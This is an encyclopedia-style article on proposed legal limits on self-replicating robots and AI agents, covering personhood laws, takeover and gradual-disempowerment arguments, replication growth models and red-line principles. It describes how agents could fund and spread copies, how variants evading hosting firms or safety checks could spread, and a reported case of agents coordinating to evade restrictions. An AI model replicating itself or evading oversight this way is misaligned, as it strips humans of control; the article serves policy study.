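# Legal and social restrictions on self-replicating robots and autonomous AI agents

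## What would be restricted, and by what kinds of law

Legal and social restrictions on self-replicating robots and autonomous AI agents are the laws, bills, proposals and customs that would deny machines the power to reproduce, engage in independent economic activity or hold public office. Lawmakers in several American states have already addressed some of these powers, mostly by declaring that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot be a legal person, as Idaho did in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Most of the other restrictions are pending bills, academic proposals and voluntary promises. The debate uses terms from robotics, computing and company law, and several of them have no settled meaning.

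### Robots, agents and degrees of autonomy

A robot is a physical machine, which the international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO, 2021) defines as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means doing a task based on what the machine senses, without human intervention, so the definition covers a self-driving car but not an arm that a person steers from a distance. AI, by contrast, can consist of software alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* notes that the two categories only overlap, since typical industrial robots follow a fixed script with no learning or reasoning, and plenty of AI never moves anything. A law about robots can therefore miss the program that makes the decisions. Sandberg (2016), in *Law-abiding robots?*, criticized a draft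 European Parliament report on robot liability for this, because it dealt mostly with machines that have bodies, although the troublesome software may run in the cloud or in another country.

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines with little human direction. For example, a program that compares flights, buys a ticket and rebooks it after a cancellation is an agent, but a chatbot that only answers a question about flights is not. This is one usable definition among many. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. The leading companies also differ. OpenAI emphasizes tasks done independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic emphasizes the model's control over its own process and tools. The lack of a standard makes research results hard to compare, and in court the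 choice of definition could decide whether a law applies. Legislation does not always define the terms it uses. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), for example, defines "land" and "body of water" but not "artificial intelligence".

Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers have graded it for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea machines under remote control, and cites the levels of driving automation as proof that such a scale can anchor regulation. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, named after the part that remains for the user:

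- Level 1, operator: the user makes the plans and calls on the agent for help.
- Level 2, collaborator: both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
- Level 4, approver: the agent comes back only for a green light in specified risky situations.
- Level 5, observer: the user can monitor the agent and little else.

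Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent may have to ask before every step, while a program that can only do arithmetic may run unsupervised in the background for months. Legislators could therefore regulate autonomy rather than intelligence. However, the "user" in this scheme may itself be an AI system, so an agent that asks permission at every step might be asking another program. A statute that relied on the levels would have to specify a human approver.

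### What counts as a copy

A machine or program self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself that can make further copies. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017) recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted a definition that would exclude trivial cases such as the growth of a crystal. His classic version of the idea was a factory that sits in a room full of parts and assembles them into a second factory.

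*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out his design. A constructor, A, builds whatever machine a blueprint describes. A copier, B, duplicates blueprints. A controller, C, runs the other two in the right order. If φ(X) stands for the blueprint of a machine X, the complete device is

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C).

The controller has the copier duplicate the blueprint, then has the constructor follow it to build a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts. The new machine then receives its own copy of the blueprint and can repeat the process. Because the blueprint is both followed and copied, the machine does not need a blueprint of its blueprint. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) illustrates the process with a version of a NASA cartoon in which a robot fetches parts from a store, builds the body of a second robot, copies its program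 across and switches it on, and the two robots then build a third.

Software agents replicate by copying files onto other people's computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an agent as self-replicating when, without human supervision, it deploys a complete and functional replica of itself on other machines. The replica includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and on which the model runs), the application code and the supporting software. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) explains that an agent built on an open model must copy the weights, which is heavy work. An agent built on a closed model copies only its own program and settings, and the copy keeps querying the developer's model over the internet. This difference matters legally because the company behind a closed model can cut off such a copy by refusing its queries, while only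 whoever controls the server can cut off a full copy of an open model.

Self-replication is difficult to define in law because the definition must specify how much the copy has to do unaided. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* argues that copying a file is not self-reproduction in von Neumann's sense, because the operating system supplies the copy command. Applied strictly, this standard would exempt every AI agent, since they all need electricity and a data centre that somebody else built. But a ban on all copying would cover ordinary backups and cloud services that start extra instances of a program when traffic rises. Drafters need a standard between these two, most plausibly one based on who decided to make the copy and whether the copy can keep running and copy itself again.

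### Legal personhood as a bundle

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Sandberg distinguishes legal subjects, which have rights and duties and can be sued, from legal objects, which have no rights or duties, however valuable they are, and can't be sued. If a cleaning robot breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour has to find a human or a company to sue.

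Companies show that a legal person need not be human or conscious. A company can own property, sign contracts, pay taxes and sue. The World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* suggests much the same powers for sophisticated robots. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, notes that American law also treats ships and municipalities as persons. In New Zealand, the Whanganui River is a legal person. None of them got the status for having a mind. Humans act for all of them, however, whereas an AI agent could exercise the powers itself.

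Legal scholars disagree about what legal personhood is. Under the orthodox theory, as Liebman describes it, anything that has legal rights or duties is a person, so almost anything could be one. Under the bundle theory, which he takes from the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, personhood is a cluster of separate "incidents", such as holding fundamental rights or being liable for harm. The bundle theory is more useful for this subject because a legislature can grant or withhold each incident separately. The most important incidents here are owning property, making contracts, suing, being liable, and holding a post such as a directorship or a ministry.

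The law already grants some legal rights and duties without others. A small child can inherit a house but generally cannot make a binding contract to sell it. A company can own the house and sue over it, but cannot sit in parliament. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (2020) recalls that women once lacked political rights that men had. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that the rights and duties given to machines should also depend on the case. An ownerless agent that does damage, for example, would need duties like those of a ship, so that its victims have something to claim against, but not the protections that people owe to a river.

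The sponsor of Utah's legal personhood statute, quoted by Liebman, said that it identifies personhood as a human being, "and that's it", but the enacted text is broader. The Utah Code defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of "a person other than an individual". Its list of eleven exclusions, which includes artificial intelligence and weather, does not mention companies. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds the same tension in Idaho, where legislators defend personhood in terms of human genetics although the state also treats corporations as persons.

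### The three powers

Reproduction includes cases such as a warehouse robot assembling a second robot from stock, loading its own program onto it and switching it on. Independent economic activity covers owning, trading and managing, as when a program holds shares in its own name or is the sole director of a company. Public office means authority over citizens. A program that votes on the budget as a member of a town council would hold public office, but one that drafts the budget for human councillors would not. Albania's government took a partial step in this direction in 2025, when it gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister.

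An AI agent needs money to run copies of itself, and those copies can earn more money. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) therefore treats earning money, acquiring computing power, installing copies and adapting to obstacles as parts of a single capability, autonomous replication. A self-sustaining agent is one that earns enough to pay for its own operation.

### The legal tools, applied to one agent

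Suppose a freelance programmer sets up an agent at level 5, tells it to earn money by writing product descriptions for online shops, and stops monitoring it. The agent opens a payment account and takes in, say, $400 a month against running costs of $150. It uses the surplus to rent a second server and install a copy of itself, which opens its own account and looks for its own customers.

An outright prohibition, which supporters call a red line, forbids an act whatever its benefits. Courts cannot usefully fine or imprison an agent, so a ban on self-replication would in practice make it an offence for a programmer to release an agent that copies itself, or for a hosting firm to knowingly rent the agent a second server. Personhood statutes are a different kind of prohibition. Utah's bars courts, the legislature and rule-making agencies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. This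 keeps an agent from owning an account, but nothing in the chapter stops it from copying itself or stops a programmer from letting it.

A licensing rule forbids an act unless an authority has approved it beforehand. The programmer would apply before letting the agent open an account or make a copy, and the authority could set conditions, such as a cap on the number of copies or a human approver for each one. The European draft that Sandberg discusses included licences for both the designers and the users of robots. Feng and colleagues propose a milder measure, "autonomy certificates" that an outside body would issue to tell other developers and agents how a given agent behaves. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial that works like a temporary licence, letting approved participants do what the general law does not yet allow. All of these measures depend on somebody applying. The firm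 that rents out the second server may see only a customer whose payment clears, so licensing works better if the firm must also ask to see the customer's licence.

A rule that makes an act void removes the act's legal effect without punishing anyone. Ohio's House Bill 469, for example, would void the appointment of an AI system as a company director (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). If the law treated the agent's contracts the same way, the agent could not sue the bank for its balance, and the hosting firm could not sue the agent for unpaid rent. The second server would keep running for as long as the firm took the payments. Voidness works well against things that exist only in law, like a title or a directorship, but hardly at all against a copy of a program. It can also hurt innocent parties. A shop that paid for descriptions and received gibberish would have no contract to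 enforce, though another rule might let it pursue a person.

An attribution rule supplies that person by assigning what a machine does, earns or damages to a named human or company. The $400 becomes the programmer's income, and the unpaid bills become the programmer's debts, including those of a copy the programmer has never heard of. Strict liability makes the rule harsher, because a claimant then has to prove only the damage and that the machine caused it. The right person can be hard to identify, since code may come from many contributors (Sandberg calls this the "problem of many hands") and some agents may have no owner left. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal built on registers and expiring digital credentials, tries to solve this by combining attribution with licensing. Every obligation in the scheme falls on a legal person, and an agent whose ownership is unclear cannot enter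 the register. An agent that loses contact with its owner loses its authority once its credential expires, and it can then no longer pass any of the scheme's checkpoints.

Voluntary and social norms don't require legislation. A developer can train its models to refuse to copy themselves, a bank can insist on a human account holder, and a hosting firm can exclude unattended agents in its terms of service. Programmers might also come to think badly of colleagues who release such agents. In the example, a norm would take effect early, when the programmer chooses between level 5 and level 4. A programmer who doesn't care what colleagues think risks, at worst, a closed account.

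### Who wants what

The participants want different combinations of these tools. Sponsors of the state bills mostly want a flat denial of personhood, often because of concerns about liability. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Cody Maynard, whose bill passed the Oklahoma House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, compared AI to a hammer and said that companies must not shift responsibility for accidents onto it. Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, counts at least nine state legislatures with such laws or bills and includes North Dakota's among those enacted, although Liebman reads North Dakota's final text as a general definition of "person", not a prohibition. Rost accepts the worry about liability but would add a sunset clause, under which a law lapses on a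 set date unless legislators renew it. Some AI researchers care more about control than legal status and argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Others would give machines some elements of legal personhood. O'Keefe and colleagues, cited in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), propose legal duties for AI agents without rights, and the European Parliament's draft suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. According to *Human Indignity* (2018), the legal scholars Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki hold that machines can already obtain legal powers, since anyone can put an algorithm in control of a limited liability company and so let it use the company's rights. Some readers see this as a loophole and others as a new form of business. Liebman objects to the Idaho and Utah statutes altogether because they exclude animals, rivers and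 any future artificial minds from the legal community.

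## Why some would withhold these powers from machines

People who want to restrict replication, economic activity and public office give separate reasons for each, but one argument underlies all three. Intelligence alone would not let machines dominate people. They would also need numbers, resources and authority, and most of these come from people, who run the data centres, recognise property titles and fill public offices. If people withhold them, even a very capable machine stays dependent. The argument depends on some powers being hard to take back once a machine has them, not on a prediction that machines will seek power.

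### A takeover would require many human mistakes

Whitby and Oliver (2000) gave an early version of this argument in *How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, a reply to three technologists who had written about machines outstripping humanity. Kevin Warwick predicted that machines would rule people because they would be far more intelligent. Hugo de Garis expected computing power to double every year and wrote of "species dominance". Hans Moravec made similar technical forecasts but took a more optimistic view of them. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day to simple invertebrates and thought a thousandfold increase in computing power could give robots the senses and movement of a reptile within the decade.

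Whitby and Oliver described three ways in which machines might come to dominate. Under tyranny, robots exercise power over people directly and without their consent. Under cultural reliance, people come to depend on robots because they prefer comfort to control, and they give up power more or less willingly. Under co-evolution, people and robots change together until people depend on robots so heavily that the relationship might be called domination. Whitby and Oliver concentrated on tyranny, which Warwick had predicted, but they thought people would have to make and enforce a fairly large number of clearly mistaken choices before any of the three could happen.

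They also distinguished being overtaken by machines from being taken over by them. Machines could surpass people at some or all tasks without ruling them, and an advanced machine culture might even avoid human contact. The restrictions in this debate concern only takeover. A law that reserves directorships for humans keeps a program out of the post but does not stop it from being better at business than any director.

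Whitby and Oliver argued that Warwick was wrong to treat intelligence as sufficient for power. The cleverest people have not ruled human societies, and political power has other sources that matter at least as much. They also saw no reason why a machine that could dominate people would want to, and suspected other writers of projecting human motives onto machines. A malicious person might program such a motive in, but Whitby and Oliver regarded human malice as a familiar and separate problem.

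Whitby and Oliver had more respect for an argument by the social scientist Perri 6 (the numeral is his surname). He held that robots would need worldly knowledge, judgement and the ability to act together before they could take over, and that they could acquire all of these only by becoming "machine persons", full participants in human society. Their rise would then look like an ordinary and legitimate gain of power. Whitby and Oliver found this argument strong but not conclusive, because research on cooperation between programs suggested that purely rational machines might learn to act together without becoming persons. The disagreement matters for legislation because, if 6 was right, any takeover would run through contracts, jobs and offices, where the law could block it. If machines could learn to cooperate in other ways, the law would block only one route among several.

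Because a takeover remained possible, Whitby and Oliver recommended an exercise in "theoretical crime prevention", which meant asking how to keep machines from acquiring a motive, the means and an opportunity. They listed failsafes, ethical programming and, perhaps most important, humans as the final arbiters of decisions. Their closing advice roughly fit the same scheme. They said people should not connect machines to the world without good reason and confidence (opportunity), should not let a contest for power depend on one type of intelligence (means), and should give machines no need or desire to compete (motive).

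Because these safeguards would sometimes fail, Whitby and Oliver worried that a takeover would become much more likely if intelligent machines were everywhere, and that machines could spread that far by usurping existing structures. They therefore wanted close scrutiny of any government order that required all citizens to have a particular relationship with a technology. When they presented the paper, someone objected that motors are already everywhere, with more in an ordinary home than most people would guess, and no takeover seems imminent. They conceded that ubiquity alone is harmless, but said that limiting it might be a necessary precaution for devices that run software and communicate with each other, because such devices can take on new functions very fast.

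They did not call for a ban. They thought a takeover was possible but neither probable nor inevitable, and they expected people to choose well. They wrote partly because others were using the danger to argue for restricting or prohibiting AI research, and they warned that society might lose an opportunity if it curtailed research out of unreasonable fear. One can accept their main claim, that domination depends on what people allow, without wanting any law.

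### Whether machines would want power

The treatment of motive is the weakest part of Whitby's paper. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across many kinds of task. It lists Whitby's work under "Little risk, no action needed", which is a poor fit for a paper that warned against complacency, but its reply is serious. It cites Omohundro and Bostrom, who argue that an agent would find resources and copies of itself useful for almost any goal. An agent that sells product descriptions could fill more orders with more servers, so it has a reason to acquire them even if it has no interest in ruling anybody.

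This reasoning concerns idealised agents that pursue their goals efficiently, and Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that good design might partly suppress the tendency. Even so, it undermines the confident claim that machines would have no motive. If nobody can count on machines lacking a motive, it matters more to deny them the means, which include replication, money and office. The survey also suggests why someone might restrict all three together. Machines that can copy themselves could gain considerable economic and political influence through numbers alone, even if each copy is no cleverer than a person.

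### Early proposals

Such fears were common among researchers before anybody proposed legal limits on machines' powers. In *Just Another Artifact*, Bryson and Kime recall a March 1995 workshop at Tufts University where participants including Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky discussed a world in which machines made all the critical decisions and would inevitably decide that humanity was not worth supporting. Over the next two decades, writers who wanted legislation mostly wanted it to regulate research. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Posner proposed a federal board to review dangerous projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival, and that Wilson proposed a treaty under which states would regulate or temporarily prohibit research once experts agreed on a "reasonable level of concern". Bill Hibbard, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*,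 wanted a political movement to regulate the machines' motives.

Moravec would have granted robots economic power and then policed how they used it. In an interview reproduced by Elon University, he imagined companies run by robots with the law written into their programming. Other companies would suppress any that went rogue, by force if necessary, and antitrust clauses would make dangerously large companies split up. The interviewer objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system looked unstable. Moravec agreed that it was unstable. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he also wanted to tax the robots' output to support people whom the robots would otherwise displace.

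The other legal and economic controls in their survey also assume that machines will trade and own things. Robin Hanson, for example, wanted laws that both humans and machines would have an interest in upholding, an early version of today's claim that rights for AI would reduce conflict. None of these proposals combines limits on copying, economic activity and holding office. That combination makes sense only to someone who wants to leave research unrestricted but keep the resulting machines out of positions of power, and few of the early writers took that view.

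Joanna Bryson came closest to giving a general reason for withholding these powers. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people rightly own robots, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that it would be wrong to let people think otherwise. In *How Society Can Maintain Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, Bryson and Theodorou (2019) added that the law rarely restores what victims lost and keeps order mainly through deterrence, by threatening people with things that hurt, such as isolation and loss. Nobody knows how to build a machine that would suffer from these as people do, they argued. They compared a machine that holds legal powers to a shell company, which separates the people who decide from the people who would be punished.

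The deterrence argument applies equally to a machine that owns a factory and to one that heads a government ministry. It is not decisive, because an agent with its own money would lose some of it if a court fined it, whether or not it felt anything. But the fine would deter the agent only if its designers had made it sensitive to losing money, and a court could not easily check whether they had.

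Under a proposal published by Imagining the Digital Future, every machine would have an individual human responsible for it at all times, responsibility for errors would extend to every shareholder, and anyone could switch off any machine, with penalties for doing so inappropriately. These rules would make independent machine activity impossible without naming any particular power, but the switch-off rule could be dangerous in a hospital.

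Legal limits have the advantage of not depending on the machine's obedience. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, Bess objects that failsafe programs and built-in moral rules beg the question, since they assume that a genuinely autonomous machine would keep respecting them. A law against machine ownership relies instead on banks and land registries. But neither that law nor a rule that makes an act legally void does much to stop a program from copying itself.

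### Losing influence without a takeover

Whitby and Oliver said little about cultural reliance. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar possibility in detail and reaches a much darker conclusion, that people could permanently lose control of the economy, the state and culture without any machine rebelling or even planning to.

They begin with why these systems serve people at all. Part of the reason is that people vote, strike and boycott. The larger part, they argue, is that the systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Somebody who wants a coffee can buy one because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer also has wages to spend. Governments need taxes, soldiers, officials and a population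 that mostly obeys without coercion. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse an order.

If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to competitors that do not. Those competitors can copy a trained AI worker for the price of the computing power, and they avoid the minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions that come with human staff. Firms and workers may also stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect automation, which would make automation more necessary when it arrives.

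People then lose both kinds of influence. Strikes have little force against an employer who can replace the strikers with software, and neither do boycotts if consumers have little money. Elections may continue, but a government funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore voters with fewer consequences. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. This is the best historical evidence in the paper, although a state that sells oil still needs human soldiers and clerks. No society has ever done without human work, so the rest of the argument is extrapolation.

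Finally, losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend those profits lobbying for rules that let them replace more. The obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but have little influence over the economy's direction. In absolute disempowerment, they cannot afford necessities because machines outbid them for land and energy. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark's comparison with Britain's working horses, which fell in number from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark observed that there was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would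 not have paid for their feed.

People, unlike horses, can own the machines that replace them, and owners might live well on the returns. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would last, and cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its enormous head start. Ownership might also pass to machines. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an investment fund that runs with no human involved, then imagines robot companies whose workers and owners are also robots. A ban on ownership by machines would directly prevent that last stage, but it would do little about the earlier ones, in which human owners replace human workers with machines.

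*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, and predicts that much of the work of managing it will be integrating AI into society carefully and meeting people's basic needs. Such a loss of control would be hard to prevent with prohibitions because each step, such as a firm buying software or a ministry automating an office, is lawful and often sensible.

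### Would people let it happen?

The strongest criticism of the gradual argument is sociological. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that it treats society as passively shaped by technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse, but hardly any that would slow the process, such as political movements, backlash or open conflict. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He expects serious social disruption to begin early, in response to the mere prospect of advanced AI.

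This criticism is partly right. The American personhood bills are a small example of resistance, and legislators introduced them long before any machine had taken their place. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise. They answer that the pressures on each institution weaken the others, and that governments with automated surveillance and policing could stop protests before they had any effect. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Resistance works while employers and governments still need people but may fail afterwards, which is one reason some give for legislating early. Jedlička's historical cases show that people have often redirected a technology, but in every case they could still withhold their labour.

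Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets and participation in markets, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and promoting cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. They expect such measures to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more profit a restriction prevents, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that keeps humans in control of its economy may fall behind one that does not.

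### If people follow the machine's advice anyway

A more basic objection to withholding formal powers is that a machine may not need them. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still officially make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's account, an AI can wield power in a company by acting as its executive, or by doing so many of its routine tasks that the human executive cannot manage without it. Suppose a finance director approves 300 payments a day on an agent's recommendation and has not rejected one for a year. A law that reserves the directorship for a human may change only whose name is on the payments.

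The best reply is that formal power determines what happens when people stop agreeing with the machine. If the agent is only an adviser, the finance director can ignore it, get a second opinion or buy a different system, and the company keeps its money. If the agent owns the money, the director has no claim to it, and anyone who wants it back must persuade a court or a legislature to take it. An owner can also reinvest its profits for decades, while an adviser accumulates nothing in its own name. And a human who signs off on the agent's advice remains answerable for the result, and so has at least some reason to check the advice. Bryson and Theodorou's point about deterrence applies to the director but not to the agent.

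The reply is convincing on ownership and office, but the right to refuse matters only to the extent that people can use it. The British monarch must still assent to every bill, but has not refused one since 1708. A human director could end up in the same position faster, especially if refusing the agent's advice means losing to a competitor that accepts it. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that the more people relied on the machines, the harder it would be to replace them, even if the machines stopped obeying.

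Formal restrictions therefore need practical measures to support them. A company or a council would have to keep people who understand the work, have another supplier available, and occasionally run without the system to check whether it still can. If a town reserves its council seats for humans but no longer employs anyone who can draft a budget, the council can reject the machine's budget, but will then have to ask the machine for another.

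## The case for banning or licensing self-replication

A program can run whether or not the law recognises it, so people who want to limit self-replication propose banning or licensing it, with penalties for the humans involved. They single out copying because copies can multiply faster than anyone can find and remove them, and because the versions that spread best tend to become the most common as the population grows.

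### How copies multiply

If every copy makes one more copy every T days, the population doubles every T days. A population that starts with N0 copies has, after t days,

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

copies. With a doubling time of one month, a single copy becomes 32 in five months and more than a million in twenty.

Owners switch off copies of a self-replicating agent, hosting firms close accounts, and some copies run out of money. Suppose each copy makes b new copies a day on average, while a fraction d of the population disappears each day. The population grows only if b is greater than d, and its doubling time is then about 0.69/(b − d) days. If d is greater, the population dies out, however capable each copy is. A government therefore has to keep the rate of copying below the rate of removal, but it doesn't have to prevent every act of copying.

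Small changes in an agent's earnings can greatly change how fast it multiplies, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an agent like the one that sells product descriptions costs $50 a day to run, earns $60, and needs $300 to start another copy. It saves $10 a day, so it can pay for a copy every 30 days. If each copy does the same and nobody removes any, one agent becomes about 4,600 in a year. If each earns $55 instead, saving $300 takes 60 days, and the year ends with about 68 agents. If each earns $50, it saves nothing and can't pay for a copy. In general, T is the start-up cost divided by the daily surplus.

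An 8% fall in income thus cuts the year-end population by more than 98%. Limits on what machines may earn therefore also limit copying. A charge of $5 a day on every unattended account would slow the agent's copying by the same amount, and a charge of $10 would stop it. If hosting firms required an identity check that raised the start-up cost to $600, the doubling time would also rise from 30 days to 60.

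The example exaggerates growth in an ordinary market. At $60 a day each, 4,600 copies would need customers to spend about $276,000 a day on product descriptions. The copies would undercut one another long before that, and copying would stop once the price had fallen by a sixth. But the example understates the risk from a criminal agent. An agent that breaks into other people's computers pays no rent or start-up costs, so limits on its income would not slow it down. The Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988, earned nothing and still spread to several thousand computers within about a day.

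Removing only some of the copies can still slow their growth. If hosting firms in the example shut down 40% of all copies at the end of each 30-day round, the population grows by a factor of 1.2 per round instead of 2, and one agent becomes about nine in a year. Shutting down half would keep the number constant.

### Why copies are hard to recall

A carmaker can recall a faulty model because it knows how many cars it sold and can trace most of the buyers. Nobody would have similar records for agents that open their own accounts with different firms in different countries. A recall that missed even one copy could fail, since in the example a single survivor could rebuild the whole population in a year.

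Late discovery makes a recall even harder. If copies double every T days and spread unnoticed for D days, their number grows by a factor of 2^(D/T). In a September 2026 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complained that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had found a way onto the internet and were coordinating to get around their restrictions. In two weeks, a population that doubles every 30 days would grow by about 38%, while one that doubles every two days would grow to 128 times its original size.

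That incident is weaker evidence for restricting self-replication than it might seem. OpenAI was running those agents itself, in an evaluation, so a ban on machines that copy themselves would not have prevented it. Companies can assemble very large numbers of agents without self-replication, but a company that starts 1,000 agents can count them, pays for them and can switch off the servers. It would have no such control over a full copy of an open model on a stranger's server.

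The Morris worm also shows how a built-in limit can fail. Its author, Robert Morris, made the program check whether a computer already held a copy. He worried that administrators would fake the result, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until machines slowed to a halt. A court later convicted him under the federal computer fraud statute for unauthorised access, not for making a program that copied itself.

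### Why variation matters

Copies can come to differ from one another. Agents edit their own instructions, owners change settings, and a copy may run on a different model from its parent. A version that spreads faster than the others gains a larger share of the population, even if nobody prefers it.

Suppose the example starts with 100 agents, one of which ignores requests to stop sending advertisements and so earns $65 a day instead of $60. Its daily surplus is $15, which lets it double every 20 days. If its copies also ignore such requests, this group grows from 1% of the population to about 40% in a year. This can happen without any agent having the goal of spreading. The same process would favour copies that hide from hosting firms or skip a safety check that costs money.

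This argument depends on how accurate the copying is. Organisms make errors when they reproduce, but a computer can compare a copied file with the original bit by bit and delete the copy if they differ. A developer could therefore prevent random mutation almost entirely. Deliberate changes are harder to prevent, because an agent that can improve its own instructions is more useful to its owner. Restrictions on replication would do more good if they also required approval for changes that a copy passes on.

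### Robots and the parts they cannot make

Robots multiply more slowly than programs because copying them requires matter as well as information. Engineers describe this difficulty in terms of closure, the share of its own parts that a machine or factory can make. A factory with 100% closure could build another from raw materials and energy, while one with 60% closure must get the other 40% of its parts elsewhere.

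The best-known design came from a NASA study in the summer of 1980, which proposed sending a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes to the Moon. Its robots would mine and refine the soil and make parts for more factories, and the seed could produce its own mass in about a year. The study divided closure into separate questions of whether the factory could make every kind of part, whether it could make enough of each, and whether it could make them fast enough. A factory might be able to make ball bearings, for example, but need ten years to make all the bearings for a second factory. The engineers expected the factory to make at least 90% of what it needed and to import the rest, such as microelectronics, from Earth. They called these imports "vitamin parts", after the substances that the body needs in small amounts but cannot make.

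Even a small shortfall in closure lets a parts supplier limit how fast self-replicating factories multiply. A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure needs 5 tonnes of imported parts for each copy. If the supplier ships 50 tonnes a year, the factories can build at most ten more a year, however many already exist, so their number cannot keep doubling. At 99% closure, the same shipment would be enough for fifty. At 100%, the supplier could no longer limit growth, so the last few per cent of closure matter far more to a regulator than the first ninety.

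In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas, who worked on the NASA study, and Ralph Merkle surveyed the subject and classified possible designs along 137 dimensions, including how much a machine can make, where its instructions come from and what it needs from its surroundings. The number of dimensions is a reason not to treat self-replication as something a machine simply has or lacks. Freitas and Merkle emphasised that a replicator need not be able to survive on its own. In what they call a broadcast architecture, machines carry no complete plan of themselves and receive each instruction from a central computer, so copying stops if the computer stops transmitting.

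The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit organisation that promotes nanotechnology, had already written similar ideas into voluntary guidelines. It began drafting them in 1999, when some people feared that molecule-sized machines might escape and convert the living world into copies of themselves. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage evolution within replicating systems and call for information to be copied without errors. They recommend encrypting the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. Other recommendations include design features such as dependence on broadcast instructions or on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, built-in termination dates, and records of what each system has copied.

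In a 2000 paper, Freitas went further and called for an immediate international moratorium on hardware replicators that could forage for themselves. He exempted software simulations, which he considered essential preparation, and biological work, which had its own rules. He and the Foresight Institute objected to replication that could continue without anything supplied by people, but they did not try to stop machines from making machines in general.

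Several of these safeguards have counterparts in software. An agent that has to query a company's closed model depends on it as a robot depends on a "vitamin", a part it cannot make itself. A credential that expires works like a termination date. Controlling supplied parts is less effective when they are easy to get elsewhere. Few factories make advanced chips, but many robots can run on ordinary ones, which are widely sold. Programs are even easier to supply, because computing power can be rented almost anywhere.

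### The wording of the red lines

Proposals about AI differ in what they would forbid. Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which came out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system builds a better system, which builds a better one in turn. The principle requires "strict safety and control measures" but prohibits neither activity. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) repeats the wording exactly, but it is a resolution and puts no enforceable duty on anyone.

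The Beijing statement of March 2024 is much stricter. Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, agreed on it at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Under it, no AI system should be "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

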